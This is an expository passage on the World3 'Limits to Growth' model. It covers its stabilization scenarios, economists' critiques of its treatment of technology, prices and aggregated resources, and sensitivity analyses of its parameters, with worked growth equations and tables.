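| The same, with doubled land yields | Pollution | Industrial output per person briefly comes close to the US level of 1970 |
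| Unlimited resources, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food | The crisis comes about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All four technologies | Resources, pollution and food together | Population is constant for a time, but growth ends before 2100 |

Pollution control cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. The team doubted that the world could do better, because the last part of any clean-up is expensive. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it.

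With doubled land yields, industrial output quadruples, which cancels the whole improvement. At 4.6% a year, the growth rate when food and services are on target, quadrupling takes about 30 years. Any one-time improvement in World3 has the same weakness if growth continues. A technology that kept improving as fast as output grew would avoid this, but the team did not test one in these runs.

These runs differ from the comprehensive technology (CT) scenario that later papers compare with data. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) describes CT as BAU2 with exceptionally fast development and adoption of technology. The cost of the technology eventually reduces industrial output, but there is no collapse. The all-technology run of 1972 ended with three crises at once and a sudden rise in deaths, so the two versions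 of World3 produce quite different results for how far technology can help.

### What it takes to stabilize the model

After testing technological changes, the team tested limits on growth itself. It first set births equal to deaths from 1975 and left everything else as in the standard run. *The Limits to Growth* reports that income, food and services per person then grew very fast until resource depletion caused industry to collapse. Holding capital constant while population grew did not prevent a collapse either.

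The next run stopped population and capital growth by setting births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1985. This avoided the severe collapse, but only for a time, because industry kept using up resources at a constant rate.

In the growth equation, setting investment equal to depreciation means choosing s so that growth is zero:

s = v ÷ (L × (1 − f))

While f is 0.05, replacing worn-out machines to keep capital constant takes 23% of output. In the two-stock calculation, stopping capital growth in 1985 makes the cheap resources last until 2037 instead of 2019, and output is only 16% below its plateau forty years after that. But keeping capital constant takes a larger share of output as resources run down. When f reaches 0.50, it takes 43%. Consumption takes another 43%, leaving 14% for food and services together.

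For a state that could last, the team combined the limits on growth with technology and a change in priorities:

- Births equal deaths from 1975, and investment equals depreciation from 1990.
- Industry uses a quarter as many resources per unit of output as in 1970.
- Industry and agriculture produce a quarter as much pollution per unit of output.
- People choose more education and health care and fewer manufactured goods.
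- Food production gets capital even where this is uneconomic.
- Farmers give priority to preserving the soil.
- Industrial capital lasts longer.

The last change has a large effect on the zero-growth rule, because raising L from 14 to 20 years reduces the share of output needed to replace worn-out machines from 23% to 16%.

The result was a population slightly larger than in the early 1970s, with more than twice as much food per person as in 1970 and a life expectancy of nearly 70 years. Average income was about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and about half the US average. Resources still declined, but slowly enough for industry to adapt. Later papers use the name "stabilized world" (SW) for runs like this, in which values and priorities change as well as technology.

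The team admitted that nobody could make births equal deaths overnight. In a more gradual version, parents had perfect birth control and wanted two children on average, and any surplus went into consumer goods to keep industrial output per person near its 1975 level. The model still reached a stable state, but with more people and fewer goods per person, because the population kept growing for decades after parents began to want smaller families.

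Stabilizing World3 may not require so long a list of policies. Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, found that a much simpler and less far-reaching policy could make the model considerably more stable. In an earlier analysis, he had suggested spending part of industrial output on resource conservation to stabilize capital and resources, which drive the other sectors. He also proposed smaller families, since otherwise population would level off through starvation. He found that World3 could sustain far fewer people and much less food than the team's assumptions about each variable suggested, mainly because pollution reduces harvests.

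Timing mattered as well as the choice of policy. The Meadows team repeated the gentler run with every measure postponed from 1975 to 2000. In those 25 years, the simulated world used about as many resources as it had used in the 125 years from 1975 to 2100 when the measures began in 1975. Population and industry had also grown much larger by 2000, and the same measures could no longer prevent shortages of food and resources before 2100.

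## What the model assumes about technology, prices and substitution

The Meadows team tested World3 by changing its policies and starting stocks, but left most of the equations unchanged. The model's best-known critics challenged the equations themselves. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published a hostile review of Forrester's *World Dynamics*, and the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique of the world models, which was known outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. Both attributed the collapse to what the modellers had left out, above all continuing technical progress and any way for people to replace a scarce material with a plentiful one.

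### Equations without data

In his review, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, Nordhaus complained that Forrester had taken none of World2's 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships "from actual data or empirical studies". The economist Steve Keen quotes the line in an article that Willer (2023) submitted to the Oregon legislature. The Sussex group made a similar complaint about World3, although it blamed the modelling team less than the state of the world's statistics. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, quotes the team's answer that Sussex was attacking "the straw man of perfection". The team argued that society needed the best models it could build now and could not wait for perfect ones.

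Nordhaus's sentence is too strong if taken literally, since Forrester adjusted World2 to pass through his estimates for 1970. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), adds that Newton also started from a law he found plausible and fitted its constant afterwards. But Newton's law then matched the orbits of the planets very precisely. World2 had one seventy-year history to match, and two quite different rules can give nearly the same figures for a while, as in the example of the two countries building machines. Bardi himself quotes John Sterman, a leading system dynamicist, who calls ignoring numerical data "sloppy and lazy".

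Nordhaus did compare one relation with data. He plotted birth rates against national income for several countries, next to a curve labelled as Forrester's assumption, and the two did not match. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that Nordhaus had misread the model. They argued that the curve showed the effect of income with food, crowding and pollution held constant, while in real countries these had changed too.

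Suppose that doubling income would by itself raise population growth by 0.2 percentage points, but that the crowding and pollution that come with higher income lower it by 0.5 points. In the data, growth would then fall by 0.3 points when income doubles, even though income alone raises it. When Forrester and colleagues ran all the equations together, the resulting birth rates had roughly the same relation to income as the historical ones. This reply succeeds, but it defends only that one relation, and only its general shape.

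Nordhaus also charged that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in World2 would quadruple pig iron output. Bardi answers that the other equations would correct this, but he does not show it. In World3, the result depends on what doubling the ore means. If the world had started with twice the resources and used twice as many, the fraction remaining would be the same, and doubling industrial capital would exactly double output. If the remaining resources instead rose from 20% to 40% of the original stock, industry would need far less capital to obtain them. Doubling the capital as well would then raise output from $30 to $160, more than fivefold.

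Some of the model's variables are also hard to match with anything statisticians measure. *Beyond the Limits* recommended an average industrial output of $350 per person, which it said could give everyone the material comforts of Europe in 1990. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) took this to mean income and found it too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11, and he could not find the production of consumer goods in the model.

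Keen accuses Nordhaus of the same fault that Nordhaus had found in Forrester. In a 1991 paper on climate change, Nordhaus had classed 87% of US output as negligibly affected, mostly because it takes place in controlled environments. Nordhaus may well have been inconsistent, but that does not change World3's lack of data. By 1992 he had softened his criticism. He accepted that the World3 team seemed to have calibrated some equations, such as the one for population, and he praised its documentation, but he still objected that nobody had estimated the behavioural equations statistically.

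In this milder form the objection stands, and it limits how much anyone should rely on the results, though it does not show that any particular equation is wrong. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's value as a policy tool. Facts alone could not settle the dispute, and *The World Model Controversy* (2005) classes it as one over theories, principles and values as well.

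### Adding technical progress

World3 included some technology, although critics often said it had none. The 2004 edition of the book, which MacNeil quotes, lists health care, birth control, agricultural improvement, and resource discovery and substitution as parts of the model's original relationships. Recycling, pollution control and unusually high land yields were switches that a user could turn on all at once in a chosen year.

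Cassen and Cointe report that the World3 team made it a rule to include technologies that were already feasible and in general use, and to leave out those that nobody had yet made to work. The team was uneasy about making the future depend on inventions whose side effects no one could assess.

World3 lacked continuing technological progress. After each switch, a given amount of capital, land and resources produces the same output forever. In an interview published in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus complained that nobody in such a world invents the computer or a more efficient engine. He said past studies had found output per unit of input rising by 1.5 to 3% a year for a century.

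The Sussex researchers added steady technical progress to the model. Adding it to farming alone moved the physical limits beyond the model's time horizon. Adding it throughout the model had "the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes", in the words of the group's Christopher Freeman. Robert Boyd made a similar change to World2 in a note in Science in August 1972. He added a stock for technology and rewrote the model's relations as a technological optimist might, and the altered version did not collapse.

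The Meadows team objected that anyone who puts exponential technologies into a model will get exponential growth out of it. It also said that the Sussex group treated technology as free, immediate and purely beneficial, when in practice it arrives late, unevenly and with side effects. The Sussex group admitted that some of its changes might look over-optimistic.

The group's own examples proved only partly right. It thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, but no fusion plant was supplying electricity in 2003. The group also expected the world to turn to oil sands and other unconventional fuels if fusion came late. That did happen, and it caused heavy environmental damage.

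Each side was right about the other, because a model that keeps growing will hit a fixed limit if it has no continuing progress, but not if it has enough free progress. Neither result shows how much progress is enough. In 1974 Nordhaus told Oltmans that nobody could say for sure what the critical rate of progress was, but in 1992 he calculated one.

### Nordhaus's threshold

*Lethal Model 2* is a review of *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus found the new model so similar to the old one that he thought the original criticisms still applied. Instead of simulating it, he wrote down a much smaller economy in which output Y depends on technology H, labour L, resources R, land T and capital K:

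Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

The exponents measure how strongly each input affects output, so a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6%. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. It allows any input to replace any other, though with diminishing returns.

He assumed that land is fixed and that capital stays in proportion to output, as in World3. Population grows at a rate n of 1% a year. Each year the economy uses 0.5% of its remaining resources, so resource use falls at a rate μ of 0.5% a year. If technology improves at a rate h, the growth of total output is:

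growth of output = h + 0.6n − 0.1μ + 0.2 × growth of output

The last term is there because capital grows with output. Moving it to the left gives:

0.8 × growth of output = h + 0.6n − 0.1μ

Output per person grows more slowly than total output by the rate n, so:

0.8 × growth of output per person = h − 0.2n − 0.1μ

Output per person therefore stops falling when technology improves at the rate h*:

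h* = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025

The threshold is growth of 0.25% a year in output per unit of input. Of this, 0.2 percentage points offset the effect of more people sharing the same land and resources, and 0.05 points offset the decline in resource use. In developed countries, output per unit of input had historically grown by 1 to 2% a year, four to eight times the threshold.

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years (start = 1) |
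|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | 0.7 |
| 0.25% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.9 |

Nordhaus also used the threshold to show how fragile long-run forecasts are, since societies slightly below it decay to extinction and societies slightly above it get richer forever. He is right, but the divergence is very slow. At 0.24% a year, output per person takes about 5,500 years to halve. Over a century, it makes little difference whether an economy is just above or just below the threshold.

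#### Four lethal conditions

Nordhaus found four conditions that each lead to stagnation or worse if there is no technical progress. Most of them involve an "essential" input, which the economy needs in some minimum amount per unit of output, however much it has of everything else.

- **Essential resources.** Output eventually shrinks as fast as resource use does.
- **Essential land.** Output stops growing, so output per person falls at the rate of population growth.
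- **A Malthusian population.** Higher incomes make the population grow faster until incomes are back at subsistence. If resources are essential too, the number of people who can live at subsistence shrinks towards zero.
- **Essential pollution.** Emissions stay proportional to output, nature removes a fixed share of the pollution each year, and a catastrophe follows if the stock passes some threshold. Output then has a fixed ceiling.

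Nordhaus illustrated the ceiling with carbon dioxide. He supposed that doubling its concentration, by adding about 600 billion tons of carbon, would be catastrophic. If carbon stays in the air for 120 years on average, nature can remove 600 ÷ 120 = 5 billion tons a year at that level. About two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year, a quarter more than the 6 billion it was emitting. Without cleaner technology, output could also grow by only a quarter. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

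He says that the Limits to Growth model satisfies all four conditions. The Malthusian condition is doubtful for World3, because parents in the model want fewer children as they get richer, even though better food and health also lower the death rate. He had told Oltmans that a stable population would relieve all the growth pains in the model. The run with births equal to deaths contradicts this, because industry still collapsed.

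#### Why doubling the resources is a poor test

The World3 team defended its conclusion by doubling resources, land yields and other quantities, and finding that growth still ended in collapse. Nordhaus compared this to putting dead rabbits into a hat and being surprised when dead rabbits come out.

In his own equations with no technical progress, doubling the resource stock doubles resource use in every year, which raises output by a factor of 2^(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 9%. Output per person still falls by 0.31% a year, so the gain is gone after 28 years. Doubling the productivity of land offsets another 28 years of decline. Neither change affects the rate of decline, which depends on technical progress and on how easily one input can replace another. A thousand runs that don't vary those two assumptions therefore can't show that collapse is a general tendency of the real world.

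The same argument limits his own result. The threshold of 0.25% depends on the exponent for resources staying at 0.1 however scarce they become. If resources are essential, the exponent rises towards 1 as they run down. In general, the threshold is:

h* = (land exponent + resource exponent) × n + resource exponent × μ

With a resource exponent of 0.5 and land unchanged, this comes to 0.85% a year. At the extreme of 1, where no other input matters, it is 1.5%, in the middle of the historical range. The comfortable margin in Nordhaus's calculation therefore comes from easy substitution as much as from technical progress.

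He more or less concedes this. He writes that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen, and that the question is ultimately empirical. Markets would not help if one of the lethal conditions held, because "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". We can't count on the historical rate of progress either. His own figures show US output per hour in the private economy growing by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.9% from 1973 to 1989.

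### How fast technology would have to improve in World3

Nordhaus's threshold does not carry over to World3, because resource use in his economy falls from the start, while in World3 it rises with industrial output. The economy with two stocks, capital and resources, gives a better idea of what World3 requires. In that calculation, capital grew by 2.4% a year from 1970, and extraction costs began to rise in 2019. Now let the resources needed per unit of output fall by a fixed percentage each year, at no cost:

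| Yearly fall in resource use per unit of output | Year in which extraction costs begin to rise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2019 |
| 1% | 2030 |
| 2% | 2050 |
| 3% | about 2110 |
| 3.5% | never |

To keep costs from ever rising, efficiency has to improve by about 3.4% a year, roughly one percentage point faster than output grows. This is a different quantity from Nordhaus's h, and it has a more ambitious aim, continued growth at 2.4% rather than a constant income. Still, it shows why the two sides talked past each other, since an improvement of 1% a year is plenty in his economy but gains 11 years in this one.

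The timing of the improvements matters too. Simons, in *Technology Benchmarks for Sustained Economic Growth*, proves for a general growth model that slow improvement in environmental technology can lead to collapse and that some faster path always prevents it. He also shows that a path only just fast enough to prevent collapse is unsafe. If a society has better technology than this at every date, its output can still fall, because it grows faster and so meets the environmental crisis sooner, when its technology may not be ready. He therefore looks for paths that remain safe if technology turns out better than planned.

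The modellers eventually added continuing technological progress to World3. The 1992 version let industry invest in pollution control, and World3-03 includes "adaptive technology". The user sets targets for pollution, resource use and food, and the year the policy begins. While the simulated world misses a target, the matching technology improves by up to 4% a year. The improvements take about 20 years to take full effect, and they raise the capital-output ratio, so industry needs more capital for the same output.

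This answers the objection about technical progress while keeping most of the team's reply to it. The 4% maximum is above the 3.4% that the two-stock economy needs, which is consistent with the comprehensive technology run, where industry declines without collapsing. The cost matters because, in the growth equation, even a modest rise in the capital-output ratio can stop growth.

The objection was right about the 1972 model, and it still applies to the standard run, which never switches on the adaptive technology. The remaining disagreement is about how fast technology improves, how long people take to adopt it and what it costs. People can look up or estimate these numbers, so the debate has made some progress since 1973.

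### Prices

When a material becomes scarce in a market, its price rises, so mining companies look for more of it and users waste less or switch to something else. Nordhaus found none of these responses in Forrester's model, and he compared its inhabitants to lemmings. "Prices don't go up; people don't get upset", he told Oltmans, and firms make no effort to economize or recycle.

World3 has no variable called price either, but some of its table functions have part of the effect that prices would. When resources run low, the table for extraction costs moves capital into obtaining them, much as a high price would. When food is short, another table moves investment into farming. The modellers could also cite resource discovery and substitution, which they counted among the original relationships.

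These tables cover only the supply side. In World3, resource use per person depends only on industrial output per person, unless the user adds a policy. A factory uses as much copper per machine when 10% of the world's resources are left as when 90% are. Prices would also respond to scarcity earlier than the model does, because owners who expect a shortage charge more long before the cheap ore is gone. In World3, extraction costs don't rise until 40% of the stock has been used.

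The objection still holds for resources. A table that reduced resource use per unit of output as extraction costs rose would have largely answered it, and the method allowed for one.

The argument about prices is much weaker for pollution, as Nordhaus himself recognized. Nobody owns the air, so clean air has no market price, and he did not expect the price system to protect it. In 1992 he added that governments could tax pollution but rarely did. The model's pollution sector might instead be missing a political response. Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group said that the model needed "an extra variable – man", meaning people who notice trouble and change their institutions.

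Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, found a gap in this argument too. The Meadows team assumed that societies recognize slow problems late, perhaps too late, and the critics did not explain why they ignored this delay. If a pollutant takes 20 years to reach its full effect, a government that waits for clear damage before acting will still face most of the damage.

### One stock for every resource and one for every pollutant

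World3 treats copper, coal and oil as a single substance, which Nordhaus called misplaced concreteness. He said natural gas was already scarce in 1974, while the raw materials for some fusion processes and plastics were practically unlimited, so an estimate of how many years of "resources" were left meant very little.

His later data show how much the differences between resources matter, and these are lost when resources are lumped together. From 1973 to 1989, productivity rose by 6.0% a year in US copper mining and by 4.3% in iron mining, but fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas. Someone looking only at metals would have concluded that depletion was a myth, even as the oil data suggested that the standard run had begun.

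The direction of the error is less obvious than the critics supposed. If a world uses equal amounts of two materials each year, and has enough of one for 50 years and enough of the other for 450, the two pooled into one stock last 250 years. This is correct only if each can fully replace the other. If industry needs both and neither has a substitute, production stops after 50 years. A single stock therefore allows full substitution among the materials in it. It restricts only substitution from outside, such as by sunlight or by materials so common that they never run out. Whether World3 is too gloomy about resources depends on which of these matters more. Splitting the stock into ten would not settle this without evidence on which materials can replace which.

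The Sussex researchers who studied the model's pollution sector concluded that it helped nobody understand pollution. They argued that treating all pollutants as one drew attention away from urgent local problems that people could still solve, and towards an imaginary race against global suffocation. Other critics expected people to demand a clean-up once local pollution became bad enough. Hecox notes that these critics also questioned the World3 team's assumption that technology could cut pollution by at most three quarters.

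Of the structural objections, the team answered the one about pollution least convincingly. Its general defence was that it wanted the broad pattern and not the details, but for pollution the details determine the pattern. A pollutant in World3 lasts 2.1 years on average once it has arrived, while the carbon dioxide in Nordhaus's example lasts 120 years. If all emissions stopped and no earlier emissions were still on their way, World3's pollution would halve in about a year and a half and the extra carbon in about 83 years, so no single half-life can describe both.

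(Treating all countries as one is a separate problem, which later world models addressed by adding regions.)

The single resource stock also has no inflow. Soil fertility regenerates in World3, but the model has no forests, rivers or solar panels to supply industry year after year. A user can imitate such renewable sources only by lowering the amount of resources industry needs. Because resource use is roughly proportional to industrial output, such a world can't sustain any industrial output forever.

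Adding an inflow of renewable resources to the two-stock economy changes where output ends up more than how it gets there. If the inflow each year equals what the world used in 1970, extraction costs begin to rise in about 2036, when output is 4.7 times its 1970 level, instead of in 2019. Output still overshoots because it has far outgrown the renewable supply. But once it falls back to its 1970 level, the inflow covers all that industry uses and the resource stock stops shrinking. Output then swings around that level and slowly settles there.

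## How far the results change when parameters change

Some critics rewrote the world models' equations to add technical progress or prices, while other researchers kept the equations and changed the numbers in them. One of World3's modellers, quoted in EncycloReader, considered some of these numbers well-known physical or biological constants and others "pure guesses" that might only have the right order of magnitude.

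Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, changed three parameters by 10% each, and the population collapse disappeared. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, varied the inputs at random a million times and found that more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape. Both results can be right, because a few specific changes can prevent the collapse even if random changes rarely alter the shape of a run.

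### Numbers, behaviour modes and policies

A model's numbers are sensitive if a small change in a parameter makes a large difference to, say, the population in 2050. Its behaviour mode is sensitive if the change turns a collapse into a levelling off. Its policy conclusion is sensitive if the change makes a different policy the best one.

The starting stock of resources affects the numbers a great deal and the behaviour mode hardly at all. When a reader of American Scientist asked why nobody had tried halving the stock as well as doubling it, Hayes replied that a smaller stock generally hastens the collapse, while a larger one delays it and makes it more severe. The two-stock economy of capital and resources gives an idea of the size of the effect:

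| Resource stock in 1900 | Extraction costs begin to rise | Industrial capital by then (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1998 | 1.9 |
| Standard | 2019 | 3.2 |
| Double | 2043 | 5.7 |

A fourfold difference in resources moves the date by 45 years and triples the size of the economy at that point, but industry grows and then declines in every case.

Tank-Nielsen argues in *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics* that whether a model counts as "sensitive" to a parameter change depends on the model's purpose. A change that doubles the size of an overshoot is serious if the model is meant to predict numbers, but matters little if it is meant to explain why overshoot happens. He would leave the final judgement to the client, the person who needs the model's results.

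He also distinguishes between changes made to find out how much ignorance matters and changes made to explore what a model can do. For the first purpose, a researcher should keep each parameter within its plausible range, and the change should correspond to something that could happen in the real world. Almost any change is reasonable for the second.

In Tank-Nielsen's experience, most parameters in a system dynamics model have little effect. Balancing loops counteract many changes, and others affect parts of the model that are inactive at the time, such as World3's labour equations in the standard run. The few powerful parameters tend to be in or near reinforcing loops, in delays, or where several loops meet.

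### Three changes of 10%

To find these parameters, Vermeulen and De Jongh changed one at a time by a small percentage and compared the effects on the model's main variables. Researchers call this local or one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. De Jongh's *Structural parameter sensitivity of the 'limits to growth' world model* (1978) continued this work using the same general approach.

Among the most powerful parameters they found were three each from the capital, population and agriculture sectors:

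- **Capital:** the capital-output ratio, the lifetime of industrial capital, and the share of industrial output that goes to consumption
- **Population:** the normal life expectancy, the length of women's reproductive life, and the normal desired family size
- **Agriculture:** the land yield factor, the fraction of land harvested, and the inherent fertility of land

They then changed several parameters together. In the best-known test, the population no longer collapsed when they raised the capital-output ratio and the consumption share by 10% and shortened the lifetime of industrial capital by 10%, all in the model year 1975.

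The growth equation for industrial capital, derived earlier, explains why such small changes are so powerful:

growth rate = s(1 − f)/v − 1/L

Before any parameter is changed, industry reinvests 30% of its output (s), obtaining resources takes 5% of capital (f), the capital-output ratio (v) is 3 years, and capital lasts 14 years (L). Each year, investment adds 9.5% to the capital stock and wear removes 7.1%, so the stock grows by 2.4%.

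Raising v by 10% makes it 3.3, and shortening L by 10% makes it 12.6. Raising the consumption share from 43% to 47.3% takes 4.3 percentage points of output away from investment, so s falls from 0.30 to 0.257:

0.257 × 0.95 ÷ 3.3 − 1 ÷ 12.6 = 0.074 − 0.079 = −0.005

Investment has fallen by about a fifth and wear has risen by about a ninth. Growth is investment minus wear, and the difference is small, so these moderate changes turn growth of 2.4% a year into a decline of 0.5% a year.

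| Change | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Capital-output ratio up 10% | 1.5% |
| Capital lifetime down 10% | 1.6% |
| Consumption share up 10% | 1.0% |
| All three | −0.5% |
| All three in the opposite direction | 5.6% |

The consumption share has the largest effect because industry gets whatever the other uses leave over, so a 10% rise in consumption cuts investment by 14%. The modeller whom EncycloReader quotes doubted this part of World3. She listed three structural assumptions as dubious and sensitive enough to worry about: the constant capital-output ratio, the treatment of investment as a remainder, and the weak effect of labour on output. The three changed parameters all act through the first two assumptions or through the wear of the same capital.

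### Whether the 10% changes refute the model

The result became part of a dispute about whether World3 could support warnings of an approaching collapse. In 2012 the Australian researcher Graham Turner argued in the journal *GAIA* that historical data closely followed the model's standard run. Rodrigo Castro of the University of Buenos Aires replied in the same journal that such warnings were premature when based on simulation models.

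In a later lecture, *General Concepts about Global Modeling*, Castro (2016) cites a 1979 review by Hugo Scolnik, according to which changes of 5% in five parameters drastically alter World3's behaviour mode. He also objects to the way World3 multiplies a normal value taken from 1970 by several effects. Each effect may be about right near 1970 conditions, but projecting far from them is risky. For example, if each of the four effects on life expectancy is 10% too low, the calculated life expectancy is 34% too low.

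Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, repeats his 2013 reply to Castro. When he reran the 10% changes, starting them in 1970 instead of 1975, overshoot and collapse still occurred, but later. Industrial output per person stayed constant for decades before it declined. In his view, the critics had unknowingly recreated part of the stabilized world run, in which people limit their material consumption.

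The growth equation supports him on the delay. Its figure of −0.5% assumes that food and services keep taking the same share of output as before. If they were exactly on target, industry could reinvest 32.7% of output even after the changes, and capital would grow by 1.5% a year. With a growing population, that could leave output per person roughly flat, as Turner found. In the two-stock economy, the date when resources become expensive depends on which growth rate applies after 1975:

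| Growth of industrial capital after the changes | Extraction costs begin to rise |
|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 2030 |
| 0% | 2060 |
| −0.5% a year | 2088 |

Without the changes, the date is 2019. A run that stops in 2100 can therefore show no population collapse even though the resource stock is still shrinking and industry will eventually decline. A collapse that seems to have been averted by 2100 may turn out to be only delayed if the same run is extended.

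Turner is also right that the 10% changes resemble what the Meadows team recommended, but they cover only half of it, because they leave population growing. The team's run with constant capital and a growing population also collapsed, which fits Turner's finding that the changes only postponed a collapse.

This does not fully answer the critics. The team presented an end to industrial growth as a great change in values that people would have to choose. If a 10% error in three rough estimates has the same effect, the world might already be on the slower path without anyone having chosen it, and the standard run would be a poor description of business as usual. To rule this out, the team would need to know the growth rate of industry more accurately than it knew the three parameters.

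#### What history can rule out

Turner's second argument relies on history as such a check on the growth rate. The modellers calibrated World3 as a whole, so population, food, industry and the other outputs all had to be reasonable for 1900 to 1970. This rules out many combinations of parameter values, though it doesn't make any single parameter more certain.

If the three 10% changes had applied since 1900, for example, with food and services on target throughout, industrial capital would have grown to 2.8 times its starting level by 1970, compared with 23 times under the original values. That difference is too large to have gone unnoticed, so the changes make sense as something that happens in 1975, such as a new policy, but not as the correction of a long-standing measurement error.

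A correction that still matches the historical record has much less effect. If the capital-output ratio were really 3.3, a capital lifetime of 15.9 years instead of 14 would bring growth back to 2.4% a year. Industry would then stop growing when 36% of the resources are left, compared with 37% under the original values, so the two errors cancel in the future as well as in the past.

Turner goes further and argues that an over-sensitive model could not have successfully forecast forty years of data. This is less convincing, because a model can be reliable during growth and unreliable afterwards. The simulated economies with half, standard and double resources have exactly the same industrial history until 1998, when the one with half begins to run short, so matching data from 1900 to 1970 gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

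The same is true of other parts of the model that become important only in a decline. In *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) adjusted 54 World3 constants at once to fit recent data, though the fit depended somewhat on the starting values. They could not estimate how strongly pollution raises mortality, because pollution had stayed below the level at which the effect begins. Calibration therefore constrains how fast World3 grows much more than how its growth stops. Castro asks whether a collapse around the middle of this century looks more or less likely after the model is compared with the years 1970 to 2000.

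### One parameter at a time or all at once

Changing one parameter at a time takes few runs and is easy to understand. A model with 50 parameters needs 51 runs, one with the usual values and one for each changed parameter. Testing every combination of high and low values would take 2^50 runs, about a quadrillion.

Testing parameters one at a time can miss their combined effect, as the growth equation shows. Any one of the three 10% changes leaves industry growing by at least 1% a year, and growth stops only when all three are made together. A researcher who tested each change separately and asked only whether growth continues would therefore find no problem.

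Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. Inman, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis to a Large System Dynamics Model*, show how to do this with a manageable amount of computation. Their model describes the US biofuels industry, and they wanted to know which subsidies most affected production. They first screened 140 inputs in 3,525 runs. The screening still changed one input at a time, but from many different starting points, which shows whether an input's effect depends on the others. They then varied the 20 most promising inputs together, along with 3 less influential ones as controls, in 192,000 further runs.

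The second stage divides the variance of the result among the inputs. For an input X and a result Y, the first-order effect is:

first-order effect = variance of the average Y at each value of X ÷ total variance of Y

An input's first-order effect is the part of the output's variance that the input explains alone. A second-order effect is the extra part that comes from two inputs acting together. An input's total effect includes its first-order effect and all its interactions with other inputs. If the total effect is much larger than the first-order effect, the input affects the output mainly through interactions, and tests that change one input at a time will underestimate its influence.

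If the three parameters in the growth equation vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%, this method attributes about 57% of the variance in growth to the consumption share, 28% to the capital-output ratio and most of the rest to the lifetime of capital. Less than 1% comes from interactions, because the three effects mostly just add up. They must total more than 2.4 percentage points before growth turns negative, which is why only the combination stops growth. Interactions would therefore matter much more if the output were whether industry grows at all, rather than how fast it grows.

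Researchers can also search directly for the combination of small parameter changes that alters the results most. *Towards an OpenModelica-based sensitivity analysis platform including optimization-driven strategies* (Danós, Pop and colleagues, 2017), whose coauthors include both Castro and Scolnik, describes a program that does this using optimization. When tested on World3, the program found a hard-to-guess set of parameters in which small changes strongly altered the model's key variables.

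Such a search shows that a dangerous combination exists, but not how likely one is. Researchers can estimate the likelihood by random sampling if they know how uncertain each input is.

### A million runs

Heath and colleagues rewrote the 1974 program in C++ and checked that it reproduced the published standard run. For a Monte Carlo analysis, they then gave each input a probability distribution and ran the model a million times, drawing a new value for every input from its distribution for each run.

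Where the 1974 technical report contained enough data, they calculated an input's uncertainty from them. Elsewhere they assigned a standard deviation according to the number of sources behind the value:

| Basis for the value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Intuition or one source | 15–20% |
| Two or three sources | 10–15% |
| Three or more sources | 5–10% |

They call these assigned values essentially arbitrary, since nobody can calculate the spread of a single data point. But the ranges show that a 10% error was not unusual for World3.

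The results varied widely. In 2030, half of the runs had populations within a range of 1.5 billion, and 90% had populations within a range of 3.76 billion. The standard deviation of population reached about 1.5 billion, or 43% of the 1970 population. The standard deviation of industrial output per person reached 54% of its 1970 value.

Dividing by the 1970 value makes these figures larger than dividing by the value at the time would. A standard deviation of 1.5 billion is 43% of the 1970 population but about 21% of the standard run's peak of 7 billion. For industrial output, the standard deviation in 2000 was about $110 per person, or 37% of the standard run's $300. The figure for pollution is 3.6, partly because pollution rises far above its 1970 level.

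Uncertainty about the death rate, measured by normalized standard deviation, stayed at about 0.2 for five decades and then doubled to 0.41 in 2040, when population begins to fall. This is further evidence that a model's agreement with data from the growth phase is a poor guide to its accuracy during the decline. The standard run was also well above the middle of the range, whether measured by average or median population.

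The shapes varied much less. Heath and colleagues base the figure of over 95% on percentile lines, which show, for example, the population that 5% of the runs fall below in each year. These lines all rose and fell in a similar way. But they are weak evidence about individual runs, because the run at a given percentile can change from year to year. If every run oscillated with its own timing, the percentile lines could be almost flat.

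The 100 individual runs they plotted are better evidence. Most followed the general course of the standard run, although some reached more than 10 billion people. In two runs the population grew slowly until the end of the simulation, and in one it stayed low throughout. These three exceptions are consistent with the 95% figure, but a sample of 100 would also be consistent with 8% of runs behaving differently.

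#### Why random changes rarely prevent the collapse

If the three industrial parameters in the growth equation have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%, growth falls to −0.5% or less in only about one random draw in twenty, because an error that slows growth usually comes with another that speeds it up. Vermeulen and De Jongh chose the direction of each change so that all of them slowed industry, which happens only occasionally in random sampling.

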